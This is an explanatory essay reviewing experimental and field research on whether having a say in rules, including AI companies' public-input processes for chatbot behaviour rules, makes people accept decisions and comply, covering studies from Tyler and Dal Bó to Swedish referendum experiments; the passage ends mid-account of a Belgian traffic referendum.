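# Does a say in an AI system's rules make people accept and obey its decisions?

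## What is the claim, and what would show that it is true?

Procedural justice is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, as distinct from the decision itself. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in courts, police work and workplaces. Their best-known conclusion is that people accept a decision more readily, even one that goes against them, if they had a chance to speak before it was made. AI companies now use the same idea. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers, and the company, which makes ChatGPT, used the rankings to propose changes to its written rules for model behavior. A key goal was to make the process behind those rules more legitimate. The company did not report whether anyone accepted the rules more afterwards.

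The claim is that taking part in setting the general rules an AI system applies (rule-making participation) makes people more willing to accept the system's decisions and follow its rules. Much of the older evidence, however, comes from people arguing or appealing their own cases, which is a different activity.

### Voice, control and obedience

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, introduced the field's basic terms in a 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*, and a later article. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their distinction between process control, which is control over the information a decision rests on, and decision control, which is power over the result. A tenant who tells an adjudicator why she should get her deposit back has some process control. If she can veto the settlement, she also has decision control. Researchers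 also use the looser word "voice" for the chance to state one's view before a decision, with or without power over the result. A company that surveys the public about chatbot behavior but makes the decision itself gives people voice without decision control.

Thibaut and Walker's experiments mimicked trials. In the adversarial trials of the United States and England, the judge or jury decides, but the two sides gather and present most of the evidence. In the inquisitorial procedure the researchers compared this with, the judge also ran the inquiry. Switching between the two changes how much say the parties have, but someone else still decides the verdict. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the book in 1977, describe an experiment in which participants were accused of business espionage in a made-up case. The researchers led some of them to believe they were guilty and others that they were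 innocent, tried them under one of the two procedures, and returned a guilty or not-guilty verdict. Both participants and onlookers favored the adversarial trial.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that this showed much about real courts. European judges do not exclude lawyers the way the laboratory version did, and college students may be warier than other people of handing decisions to a third party. A more important limitation here is that the participants rated fairness and satisfaction but had no rule to obey. Sevier also notes that Thibaut and Walker had a theory of how to design procedures but no theory of institutional legitimacy.

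In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey less out of self-interest than because they think they should. He held that they think so partly because of their own morals and partly because they see the authorities as legitimate. Whether they saw them as legitimate depended heavily on whether the authorities followed fair procedures, and procedures seemed fair partly because people had a chance to express themselves. The book is based on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984, and again with 804 of them a year later (Hamilton, 1991, *Understanding Legal Compliance*).

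The study measured obedience by what people told an interviewer. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, recount that all 1,575 respondents in the first round, held in Chicago in 1984, said they had never taken inexpensive items from a store without paying. Some of those answers were presumably false. For the second round, the researchers had to add answers close to "never", such as "almost never", to get any variation.

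### Why having a say might matter

One explanation is that people like procedures that let them tell their side of the story because doing so gives them a better chance of getting the result they want. This was roughly Thibaut and Walker's view.

The other explanation is about standing. Tyler and Mentovich hold that fair treatment reassures people that they are valued members of a group. They cite an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which an experimenter treated students disrespectfully while wearing a sweater from either Berkeley or its rival, Stanford. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater and so appeared to belong to their own group.

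These accounts make different predictions. If voice matters because it can change the outcome, it should stop working once people realize that nobody will act on what they say. If it matters because it gives people standing, it could help even those who lose, provided they see whoever is listening as an authority within a group they belong to. People who use a chatbot may not see its maker that way, since they mostly just have a subscription, unlike Chicagoans, who belong to their city. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, raises a related worry that private companies can adopt hearings, written reasons and appeals and still lack any authorization from a political community.

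The effect of public input may also depend on the kind of question being decided. Thibaut and Walker wanted adversarial procedures for conflicts of interest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a neutral investigator for disputes about scientific fact. In one of Sevier's experiments, people were more willing to treat a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the dispute in this way. Some of an AI system's rules turn on questions of fact, such as what dose of a medicine is safe, and others don't, such as how frankly a chatbot should talk about sex. If Sevier's result carries over, public input should increase acceptance more for the second kind of rule.

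### The causal chain

Put together, the theory runs like this:

participation → perceived fairness → perceived legitimacy → acceptance and compliance

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority or system has the right to decide and that people ought to follow it. Acceptance is a stated willingness to live with a decision, which researchers usually measure by survey. Compliance is observed behavior that follows a rule, decision or recommendation. People often show one of these without the others. A driver can tell a pollster that the speed limit is reasonable and then drive well over it on the way home, while another who considers the limit illegitimate keeps to it because of the cameras.

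Whether the claim can be tested also depends on how legitimacy is defined. *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several meanings used in political science: a judgment that an authority meets certain standards, trust or confidence in it, and willingness to defer to it. Under the last definition, saying that legitimacy produces acceptance is close to a tautology. A survey that measures legitimacy by asking about acceptance, or the reverse, doesn't test whether one produces the other.

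Each link needs its own evidence, because strong evidence for one doesn't show that the next one holds. In a simple linear model where participation affects compliance only through these links, the total effect is the product of the effects of each link, so every imperfect link weakens it. If three links each have an effect of 0.5, on a standardized scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship, the total effect is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

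Research on policing and the law has tested the later links most heavily. Walters and Bolger (2018) pooled 64 studies and found that procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance all correlate with one another. However, data that followed people over time did not support a direct path from procedural justice to compliance. Correlations also don't show which of these causes the others. Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, address the objection that legitimacy may shape perceptions of fairness, and that compliance may shape both. For example, someone who already distrusts the police can easily see rudeness in an ordinary traffic stop. Hamilton (1991) had warned that Tyler's causal models were theories that fitted the data, and that other models might fit as well.

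Researchers still disagree about how much procedural justice matters. *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, a 2020 review of the policing evidence, is cautious about any effect on crime but reports encouraging signs that training can change officers' attitudes. Posch's thesis, which draws on a randomized trial in Scotland and several other experiments, finds causal evidence that procedural justice is central. Even if Posch is right, most of this work doesn't show whether a say in the rules makes people feel fairly treated, because it starts from how fairly people think an authority treated them. That feeling also depends on neutrality, respect and trust, not only on voice. Tyler and Mentovich distinguish fairness in creating a policy from fairness in carrying it out, and they want both, but the studies they describe are mostly about police officers, judges, doctors and employers dealing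 with people under existing policies.

### How the idea reached AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave AI researchers their standard argument for fair process. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold conflicting views about how to live. Even if somebody found the true moral theory, evidence and argument would probably not persuade everyone else of it, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on those who disagree. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the correct morality. People could then endorse the chosen principles for their own different reasons.

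Gabriel considers several ways to choose principles for AI. One is to start from what people already share, such as support for human rights. Another is to work out what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. A third is to use voting and public discussion, which Gabriel links to legitimacy. A good argument can show that a principle is justified, but a democratic process can also show that people have actively endorsed it. On Gabriel's account, this endorsement makes the principle binding in a way it would not otherwise be.

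This is an argument about what gives a rule its authority, not a forecast of how people will feel or behave. Gabriel does, however, want principles that people go on affirming once they have seen them at work, and a researcher could check that. Later writers moved closer to a forecast. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Citing Gabriel, they add that people who disagree with the principles may still be happy with the results of a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also takes up Gabriel's argument and points to such exercises as attempts to draw principles from the public.

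The claim that a process gives rules authority needs different support from the claim that people will feel that it does. Many of the losers in a fair lottery may believe it was rigged. People can also enjoy taking part in a company's consultation even if the company then ignores everything they said.

### Which rules, and who obeys them?

"An AI system's rules" can mean several things. OpenAI's Model Spec is a written specification of model behavior; OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mix of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises partly in response to public feedback. An allocation algorithm has rules in the form of weights. If a city ranks applicants for public housing by formula, someone has to decide how many points to give for each year on the waiting list, for a disability, and for a third child. A moderation policy defines which posts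 an online platform and its enforcement software should take down.

Compliance looks different in each setting. Members of an online forum either follow the posting rules or break them, and the platform can count the violations. Applicants for housing have little to obey, but they can accept their rank, appeal against it or try to game the formula, and a housing officer can follow the ranking or override it. With a chatbot, it is the model that is supposed to follow the specification. Users can follow the model's advice, accept a refusal as final, try rewording the request to get around it, or switch to a competitor. So a finding that people keep forum rules they helped to write would not show that they would accept a chatbot's refusal.

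It also matters who is supposed to feel the effect. Some people take part, some only hear that others did, and the rest know nothing about it. Kim and colleagues studied the second group. They had 2,083 South Korean adults read about a local policy and randomly varied whether the story included a citizens' forum. For a product with millions of users, the third group is likely to be by far the largest. These people can't feel consulted through a process they don't know about, so participation can affect them only by changing the rules themselves.

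Early research found a difference between participants and observers. Thibaut and Walker studied what made the adversarial trial appealing, and Diamond and Zeisel report the result. Each of three features made participants more satisfied: a second lawyer, a lawyer on the client's side, and a lawyer the client had picked. For observers, only the second lawyer made a difference.

### What gets in the way of an answer

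Suppose a company finds that people who helped write its chatbot's rules rate those rules more highly than other users do. At least three things other than participation could explain this.

People who give up an evening to discuss chatbot behavior probably differ from those who ignore the invitation, and they may have liked the company better from the start. Organizers also filter participants. Huang and colleagues screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Such filters may be practical, but the people who remain are not a random sample of those who will live under the rules.

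Participation also changes the rules. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on the developer's, and the first showed less social bias across nine dimensions. If users preferred that model, it might be because it was less biased. That would be a good reason to consult the public, but it would not show that people accept rules because they had a say in them.

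Another factor is outcome favorability, meaning whether the decision gave the person what they wanted. People tend to like a process that gives them the result they wanted. Kim and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people who dislike a result sometimes call the process unfair, particularly when its fairness was unclear to begin with. Consultation tends to produce rules that many of the participants favor, so they may like the consultation simply because they got their way. The harder test is losers' consent, which is the acceptance of a decision by people who wanted a different one.

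### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment could deal with all three. Take a platform with many small discussion groups and an automated moderator, and two possible rules that are about equally annoying to follow: every post must cite a source, or every post must stay under 200 words. Some weeks beforehand, a general questionnaire asks users which they would prefer, without mentioning that either might come into force. (Ask them openly, just before the decision, and everyone has had a voice, which ruins the comparison.)

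The researchers then assign the groups at random to one of four conditions:

- Members vote, and they know there is an even chance that the vote will bind and an even chance that a coin toss will pick the rule instead.
- Members send in comments, and a coin toss they know about picks the rule.
- Members only hear that users elsewhere on the platform took part in choosing the rule.
- Members learn the rule and nothing more.

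The first condition gives people a share of decision control, the comments give them voice alone, and the remaining conditions represent people who take no part in the decision. Random assignment removes self-selection. Comparing people who live under the same rule keeps the content fixed, and comparing people who had wanted the same rule separates the effect of having a say from the effect of winning. Groups that vote a rule in will contain more of its supporters than groups that get it by coin toss, so people have to be matched individually on which rule they earlier said they wanted. For the same reason, the cleanest comparison uses groups where the coin decided, although members may resent seeing a toss replace their vote.

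Over the following months, the researchers survey everyone about fairness, legitimacy and acceptance, and count the posts that break the rule. They also have to track who leaves, because if the people angriest about losing quit in the first week, the results will overstate how obedient the whole group is.

Suppose that, among users who got the rule they opposed, 60 percent of posts follow it when the users had no say and 70 percent when they had one. If the rule and the users' prior preferences were the same in both groups, this gap would be strong evidence that having a say changes how losers behave. If the gap appeared only among winners, having a say would only make people more content with a rule they already liked. If it appeared in the survey but not in the posts, having a say would affect acceptance but not obedience. If it appeared among voters but not among users who only heard that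 others had taken part, asking 1,000 people would do little to make everyone else follow the rule out of a sense of fairness.

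## Do people obey rules more when they helped to choose them?

In some laboratory games, people follow a rule more closely when they voted it in than when somebody imposed it on them. The effect appears mainly among people who already wanted the rule, and it did not appear in several other experiments, including a large one on property tax.

Psychologists first measured how fair people thought a procedure was. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a goal for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was fixed, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards, then those who never spoke. Influence over the goal can't explain why students who spoke afterwards gave higher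 ratings than those who never spoke, so this supports the view that voice matters partly because it gives people standing. The even higher ratings from students who spoke beforehand suggest that a chance of influence matters too. But the experiment didn't test obedience, since a student who misses a goal hasn't disobeyed anyone.

Field studies come closer to measuring obedience. Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But people who manage to agree on a rule may be unusually cooperative to begin with, and might have obeyed a rule no matter who wrote it.

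### A vote that a computer could overrule

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University in the United States into groups of four and had them play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each round against a randomly drawn member of their group. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. By the tenth round, only 7 percent of students were cooperating.

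Each group then voted on whether to change the payoffs. The change amounted to a 12-point fine for defecting against a cooperator. It cut the defector's payoff from 60 points to 48, just below what cooperating would have earned. About 53 percent of the students voted for it.

The computer then chose at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority decided whether the group would get the fine, and the computer broke ties. If it didn't, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. Players saw on their screens whether there was a fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided this, then played ten more rounds.

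Everyone had voted, including those whose votes the computer ignored. So the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group had chosen them. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round after the vote:

| What happened | Voted for the fine | Voted against it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group voted the fine in | 81.8% | 41.2% | 72.2% |
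| The computer imposed the fine | 57.6% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| The group voted the fine down | 24.0% | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| The computer ruled out the fine | 23.5% | 3.8% | 15.0% |

Among groups whose votes counted, cooperation was 72.2 percent with the fine and 17.5 percent without it, a difference of 54.7 percentage points. Dal Bó and colleagues split this difference into three parts.

- **Selection.** Supporters made up 76 percent of the students in groups that voted the fine in, but only 31 percent in groups that voted it down. Supporters also cooperated more when there was no fine, by 24.0 percent to 14.5. Multiplying the 45-point difference in the share of supporters by this 9.5-point difference in behavior gives about 4.3 points.
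- **The rule itself.** When the computer imposed the fine, cooperation was 34 points higher among supporters, and 38 points higher among opponents, than when the computer ruled it out. Weighting these figures by the 76 percent of supporters and 24 percent of opponents gives 35 points.
- **Having chosen it.** The same calculation for groups whose votes counted gives 50.5 points. The fine therefore did 15.5 points more when the group had chosen it.

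The published article gives 36 and 14 percentage points for the last two parts, but the cooperation rates it reports give 35 and 15.5. With either pair of figures, having chosen the rule accounts for roughly a quarter of the total difference, and the fine raised cooperation about 40 percent more when the group had voted for it.

All of this benefit came from the fine's supporters, who cooperated 24 points more when their group had chosen the fine than when the computer had imposed it. Opponents cooperated almost equally in the two cases. This is weak evidence against losers' consent, because only 17 opponents were in groups that voted the fine in, and the study could easily have missed a true effect of 15 points in either direction.

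From the third to the sixth round after the vote, opponents of the fine cooperated about 30 points more if their group had chosen it than if it had been imposed on them, but the effect then faded. The researchers attribute the extra cooperation partly to opponents meeting supporters who were cooperating. An opponent who cooperates because everyone else does helps the group, but may have no particular respect for the vote.

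### What was the vote doing?

A vote can change behavior just by revealing what other people want. This matters a lot in the Brown game because, even with the fine, players can expect to earn more by cooperating only if the other player is more than about 94 percent likely to cooperate too. If the fine passes, a player learns that at least half the group voted for it, and may become more hopeful that the other player will cooperate.

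In 2009 Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with 148 more students. They told them either that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine or that at most two had. When the computer imposed the fine, supporters who knew that at least two members had voted for it cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, still well below the 81.8 percent in groups that had chosen it. On these figures, information accounts for about a fifth of the effect. This comparison is less well controlled than the original one because it compares students from 2009 with students from 2006.

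The vote may also have given players a common signal to start cooperating, or established a norm. Another possibility is that the computer annoyed people by asking for their votes and then ignoring them. Some of the 24-point gap could then come from people's reaction to being overruled, rather than from any benefit of consulting them.

Playing this game also differs from obeying a rule. Nobody told the players to cooperate, and the instructions described only a new set of payoffs, without mentioning fines or taxes. So the experiment shows that people respond more strongly to an incentive they have chosen, but it does not test whether they would also obey a prohibition they had chosen.

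### Where the effect disappears

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalyzed the Brown data with a method that doesn't require knowing how people under an imposed rule would have voted. They took the behavior of supporters and opponents in groups that chose the rule, and weighted each by its share of the whole population rather than its share of those groups. This reduced the raw difference in cooperation from 22 points to 13, which was still statistically significant.

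They then tried the method on a new experiment with 216 students at the University of York in England. The students spent 20 minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, and could browse the internet instead. They were paid either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on the pay scheme, and the computer picked it for the others.

Students in groups that voted for piece rates got 47.8 sums right on average, while students who had piece rates imposed on them got 41.0. This looks like a success for workplace democracy. But under piece rates, the students who had voted for them got 51 sums right and those who had voted for the flat fee got 36, and the groups that chose piece rates naturally contained more of the former. Weighting the two kinds of voter properly cut the difference to 3.5 sums, which could easily be chance. (The journal version, Dal Bó, Foster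 and Kamei (2024), in *The democracy effect*, likewise reports an effect in the Brown data and none in the new experiment.)

The York results don't rule out an effect of voting of several sums per student. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that a vote may affect behaviour only when people's best choices depend on what others do. This was the case at Brown, where a vote could change what each player expected the other to do. At York, each student's pay depended only on that student's own sums. If they are right, voting should help most with rules that people follow only if others do. For example, a forum member may not want to be the only one citing sources. Someone deciding whether to reword a request that a chatbot has refused has less reason to care what other users do.

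The effect also seems to depend on what people think makes a rule legitimate. Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values*, ran an experiment with 150 students at a Beijing university and 149 factory workers from Hubei province. In groups of three, each participant received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid half a token to each of the three, so giving helped the group but cost the giver. A law required everyone to put in all 10 tokens, and anyone who didn't lost two tokens. Obeying cost a player five tokens, more than the penalty, so a selfish player would still disobey. Compliance with this law is therefore a better measure of obedience than cooperation at Brown is.

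Participants contributed 47 percent of their tokens when there was no law, 60 percent when the experimenters imposed one and 50 percent when they voted on it. Only 37 percent of the groups that voted adopted the law, so the 50 percent average mostly reflects groups without one. In groups that voted the law in, people contributed 59 percent, almost the same as under the imposed law. Supporters gave about half a token more when the law came from a vote than when it was imposed, and opponents gave about half a token less, but both differences could be due to chance.

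Voting did lower some supporters' contributions when the law failed. Supporters who learned that neither of the other two players had voted for it gave 1.6 tokens less than they did when the experimenters simply ran the game without a law. Losing the vote could have discouraged them, as could learning that the other two players didn't want to be made to contribute.

Vollan and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment by the economists Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, which used much the same game. In that experiment, people contributed 64 percent under a law they had voted in, but only 38 percent under an imposed one. The Chinese participants responded to the voted law in about the same way, but they also obeyed the imposed one.

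Answers to a questionnaire after the game suggest a possible reason. Participants who put more weight on obeying authority contributed more under the imposed law than under voting, by about one token for each standard deviation on the scale. Those who scored below average contributed equally under both procedures. This is a correlation, and people who value obedience may differ from others in many ways. Still, it appeared among both students and workers, and it fits a suggestion by the political scientist Lily Tsai. In MIT's *How government accountability and responsiveness affect tax payment*, she discusses an experiment in which a government's responsiveness to citizens did not raise tax payment as the researchers had expected. She suggests that a chance to take part in a laboratory decision may mean less to people who have no direct way to give input in ordinary life.

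### Taxes that nobody enforces

Taxes are a useful test because most people would rather keep the money. In an experiment at the University of Trento in Italy, Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation*, compared two reasons for paying. One is that people had a say in where the money goes, which political scientists call input legitimacy. The other is that they approve of where it goes, which is called output legitimacy.

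Each of the 98 participants could earn 100 units by moving sliders on a screen, and the instructions asked them to pay 30 units in tax. They knew that there was no audit and no penalty. The money would go to one or more of ten organizations, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants marked which of these they found acceptable, and then stated how much tax they would pay under each of four procedures:

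| How the recipient is chosen | Average tax paid, out of 30 | Paid in full |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 4.3 | 3% |
| The most popular organization takes everything | 8.2 | 5% |
| The three most popular share the money | 10.9 | 7% |
| Every organization gets a share in proportion to its support | 11.5 | 14% |

So having a say more than doubled the average payment, though even under the most generous procedure most people kept most of the money.

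However, the fine at Brown was the same whether the group or the computer had chosen it, while at Trento the procedure changed where the money was likely to go. A random draw might well send it to the army or the tax authority, which few participants found acceptable. Most expected the others to favor the same organizations they did, so any kind of vote was likely to give them what they wanted. This difference in likely outcomes explained nearly all of what they were willing to pay to avoid the random draw.

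Engel and colleagues found that the expected recipients didn't fully explain the tax payments, since the procedure still made a difference after accounting for them. They concluded that having influence over a decision in itself gives the decision some legitimacy, even when the result isn't what the person wanted. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026), which discusses how AI might affect the authority of governments, omits this remaining effect from its summary of the study. Engel concludes there that participants sought input legitimacy "as a technology to achieve output legitimacy".

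The experiment can't settle whether the blunter summary is right. The team had planned for 134 participants but ran out of people to invite. Each participant also saw all four procedures side by side, which made the differences obvious and may have led people to answer as if the procedure ought to matter. People who approved of few of the recipient organizations paid less under every procedure, and having more influence did not close the gap.

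Earlier tax experiments, which Engel and colleagues review, had mixed results. In 1993, James Alm and colleagues found that people paid more tax when participants chose by majority vote how to spend the money than when the experimenters chose. In a 1999 experiment, groups voted on enforcement, and payments fell when they voted for less of it. Feld and Tyran found in 2002 that people who had voted against enforcement were very likely to evade tax even when the majority wanted enforcement.

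Participants in these experiments could affect the result, but Lamberton, De Neve and Norton (2014) tested voice alone in *Eliciting Taxpayer Preferences Increases Tax Compliance*. Participants who could state non-binding preferences about how to spend a laboratory tax complied 16 percent more than those who couldn't. This result is encouraging for a company that wants to consult people but keep the decision to itself, though participants may have hoped that somebody would act on their preferences. *Voice and Punishment*, an online survey experiment in 50 countries, also found that letting people tell the government how they would spend its money improved their tax morale, which is their attitude toward paying taxes. The survey didn't measure whether they paid.

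### From feeling consulted to obeying

Voting can also improve attitudes in real communities, even when it hardly changes the decision. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects, such as roads or water supplies, either through meetings of representatives or through a direct vote. Villagers who could vote directly were far more satisfied, knew more about the projects and thought they would benefit more from them. The two methods mostly led to similar projects, so it is difficult to attribute the extra satisfaction to people getting their way.

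Villagers in the voting villages also reported more willingness to contribute to the projects, which is acceptance rather than compliance.

Researchers who study procedural justice and the law mainly disagree about whether such feelings lead to obedience. Nagin and Telep (2017), in the first of two reviews called *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, argued that the evidence for this link was mostly correlational. People who think the police treat them fairly report breaking the law less, but their upbringing or neighborhood could explain both. To show cause and effect, researchers would have to change how authorities treat people and see whether those people obey more.

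Walters and Bolger's pooled correlations address part of this by showing that the theory doesn't rest on a few surveys with chance results. But pooling doesn't remove a common cause present in all the studies. The missing direct path from procedural justice to compliance doesn't refute Tyler, because in his theory fairness affects compliance through legitimacy. Still, the evidence is much too weak to support Engel's (2026) claim that research has shown fair treatment to be the most important source of compliance with almost any legal rule.

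*Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States* (Grieco, Kamara and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of experiment the critics asked for, run in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. The researchers worked with the city council during a reform that increased property tax bills fivefold overall. They invited 1,809 property owners to join WhatsApp groups, where they could discuss local problems with neighbors and politicians, propose projects and vote on them. The city then carried out the winning projects, worth about $1,500 each. A control group received the same public services but had no part in choosing them.

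The team published the results in *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?*, an article for the International Growth Centre, a research organization. Participants trusted local politicians more, were more satisfied with public services and felt that the government listened to them more. These gains lasted for months and appeared among both supporters and opponents of the mayor's party. Only participants received a message when a project was finished, so some of their added satisfaction may have come from that news rather than from having a say.

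Yet participants were no more likely than the control group to pay their property tax. Payment rose by 7.4 percentage points among supporters of the mayor's party, about a third above its earlier level, and fell by 4 points among opponents. Grieco and colleagues think people learned from the online groups where the parties stood on the tax reform, which the mayor championed and other parties opposed, and then followed their own side.

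Legitimacy rose in both camps, so it can't explain this split. It may still have made everyone slightly more willing to pay, with party loyalty adding to that effect in one camp and outweighing it in the other. The property owners had also voted only on how to spend a little money, not on the tax itself. An opponent of the reform could reasonably think better of the council for letting them choose a new water tap and still not pay the tax.

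## Do people who lose a decision accept it because they had a say?

People who lose a decision tend to see the process as fairer if citizens had a say in it, but they are often no more willing to accept the result. In experiments that vary both the procedure and the result, acceptance depends far more on whether people got what they wanted than on the procedure. Similarly, opponents of the mayor's party in Freetown felt better heard but paid no more tax.

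### Winning counts for more than voting

Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, ran two survey experiments that varied whether respondents had any influence over a decision and whether they got the result they wanted. In an earlier outline of the project, *The Legitimacy of Collective Decisions*, Arnesen had expected both to make people see the decision as more legitimate. Respondents who got the result they wanted found the decision much more acceptable, but influence generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for the view that citizens prefer a "stealth democracy", which involves them as little as possible. That conclusion goes well beyond the result, because someone can be indifferent to influencing one decision in a survey and still object strongly to losing the right to vote.

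Researchers on a larger project in Sweden looked more closely at the link between having a say and accepting a decision. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports 28 experiments. In most of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools, and gave their own preference. They next learned what the decision was and whether citizens in a referendum, elected politicians or expert administrators had made it. They then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

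One of these experiments involved 312 travelers at Gothenburg's central station. They rated a decision 0.285 points fairer, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a referendum made it instead of experts. Each point of perceived fairness went with 0.378 points more acceptance, so the referendum raised acceptance through perceived fairness by about 0.108 (0.285 × 0.378). Its total effect on acceptance was slightly smaller, at 0.097. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times the referendum's total effect.

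This was one of the better results for the referendum. Fifteen of the comparisons were between a direct vote and a decision by experts or politicians. Across these, the vote raised acceptance by a simple average of 0.06, while getting the preferred result raised it by 0.34. The vote significantly increased how fair people thought the process was in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but it significantly increased their willingness to accept the decision in only six.

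Part of the explanation is that in 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got what they wanted also rated the process as fairer.

The link between fairness and acceptance may also be weaker than it looks, because researchers can randomly assign people to a referendum but can't randomly assign how fair they find the decision process. In three of the Swedish experiments, the vote lowered acceptance once the statistical model accounted for fairness. This may be because some people trust experts or politicians more than their neighbors, but it could also be because the model overestimates the effect of fairness.

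Nine of the experiments involved a real decision. Esaiasson and colleagues gave school classes about $290 each to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. Three of the comparisons were between a direct vote by the class and another procedure. Voting raised perceived fairness by 0.20 to 0.27, but its effect on acceptance ranged from −0.04 to 0.07. These classes had all discussed the choice for about 20 minutes beforehand, so even students without a vote had some say, which may have reduced the difference.

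Another classroom comparison tested voice alone. An expert made the decision, and students either could or could not discuss it first. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but acceptance by only 0.015. With 118 students, the comparison could have missed an effect of up to about 0.1. Still, it is closer than any referendum to the case of a company that asks for comments and then decides by itself.

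Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a reasonably democratic government can do little to get people to accept a controversial decision by changing how it reaches that decision. They acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years, an effect their experiments could not measure.

### Which losers should researchers compare?

Werner and Marien (2020) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Process vs. Outcome?*. Across 12 experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants in total, people rated participatory processes as fairer than decisions by elected representatives, even when the result went against them. In one experiment, participants watched a film about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality.

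Werner and Marien argue that much of the dispute is about the benchmark. They would rather compare the losers of a participatory decision with the losers of an ordinary decision by representatives. Participation then helps if it makes losers think better of the process, however happy the winners are. Another benchmark is whether participation shrinks the gap between winners and losers, but by that standard a procedure that makes both groups happier by the same amount would not count as an improvement.

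The last of the Swedish experiments shows how much the choice matters. Esaiasson and colleagues asked a random sample of 1,001 adults about a local ban on begging, which was then a live political issue. Respondents learned that either a referendum or the municipal council had made the decision. The table shows how much higher each group scored than people who had lost a council decision, on scales from 0 to 1:

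| | Perceived fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a referendum | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Won a council decision | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| Won a referendum | +0.38 | +0.44 |

(These figures add up the published effects, which assumes that a referendum helps winners and losers equally.)

The fairness results partly support both sides of the dispute. People who lost the referendum rated the process fairer than people who lost in the council did, but less fair than people who won in the council did. The choice of comparison group hardly affects the conclusion about acceptance. Losers were only 0.02 points more accepting after a referendum than after a council decision, and the true difference could easily be zero.

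Werner and Marien's benchmark is the right one for anyone deciding whether to consult people, because the realistic alternative is to decide without them. But their finding is about perceived fairness, and the Swedish results suggest that a similar gain in acceptance is unlikely.

In *The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy*, Hankinson ran two survey experiments that partly test whether people call a process fair only because they expect it to give them what they want. Respondents judged a process for granting permits for wind turbines, and they saw it as less fair and less legitimate when the state controlled it and the public had little input. This was true both for respondents who first learned whether the turbines had won approval and for those who didn't, so their views of the process were not just a reaction to the result.

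The process still affected legitimacy only about half as much as getting the preferred result did, which is close to the Swedish ratio for fairness (0.12 to 0.26). Some of the process effect may reflect a preference for local over state control rather than a desire for a chance to speak.

Some evidence suggests that the right procedure can make up for losing. Vittori and colleagues (2024) had Italians judge decisions on divisive policies and found that some procedures left losers as satisfied as certain groups of winners. But getting the result they wanted was still crucial to how fair people thought the process was. The Italians' favorite procedure was a referendum in which citizens decided alone, which very few companies would offer their users.

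### A vote on traffic

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a decision. Marien and Kern (2017), in *The Winner Takes It All*, followed a real one in the Belgian city of Mechelen. The city wanted to reduce through traffic in the Nekkerspoel neighborhood. Some residents protested because they feared the plan would make it harder for them to get around. The city let them draft an alternative and promised to carry out whichever plan won a local referendum. In April 2015, about 2,000 of the 7,700 eligible residents voted, and 63 percent chose the residents' plan. The city introduced it within weeks.

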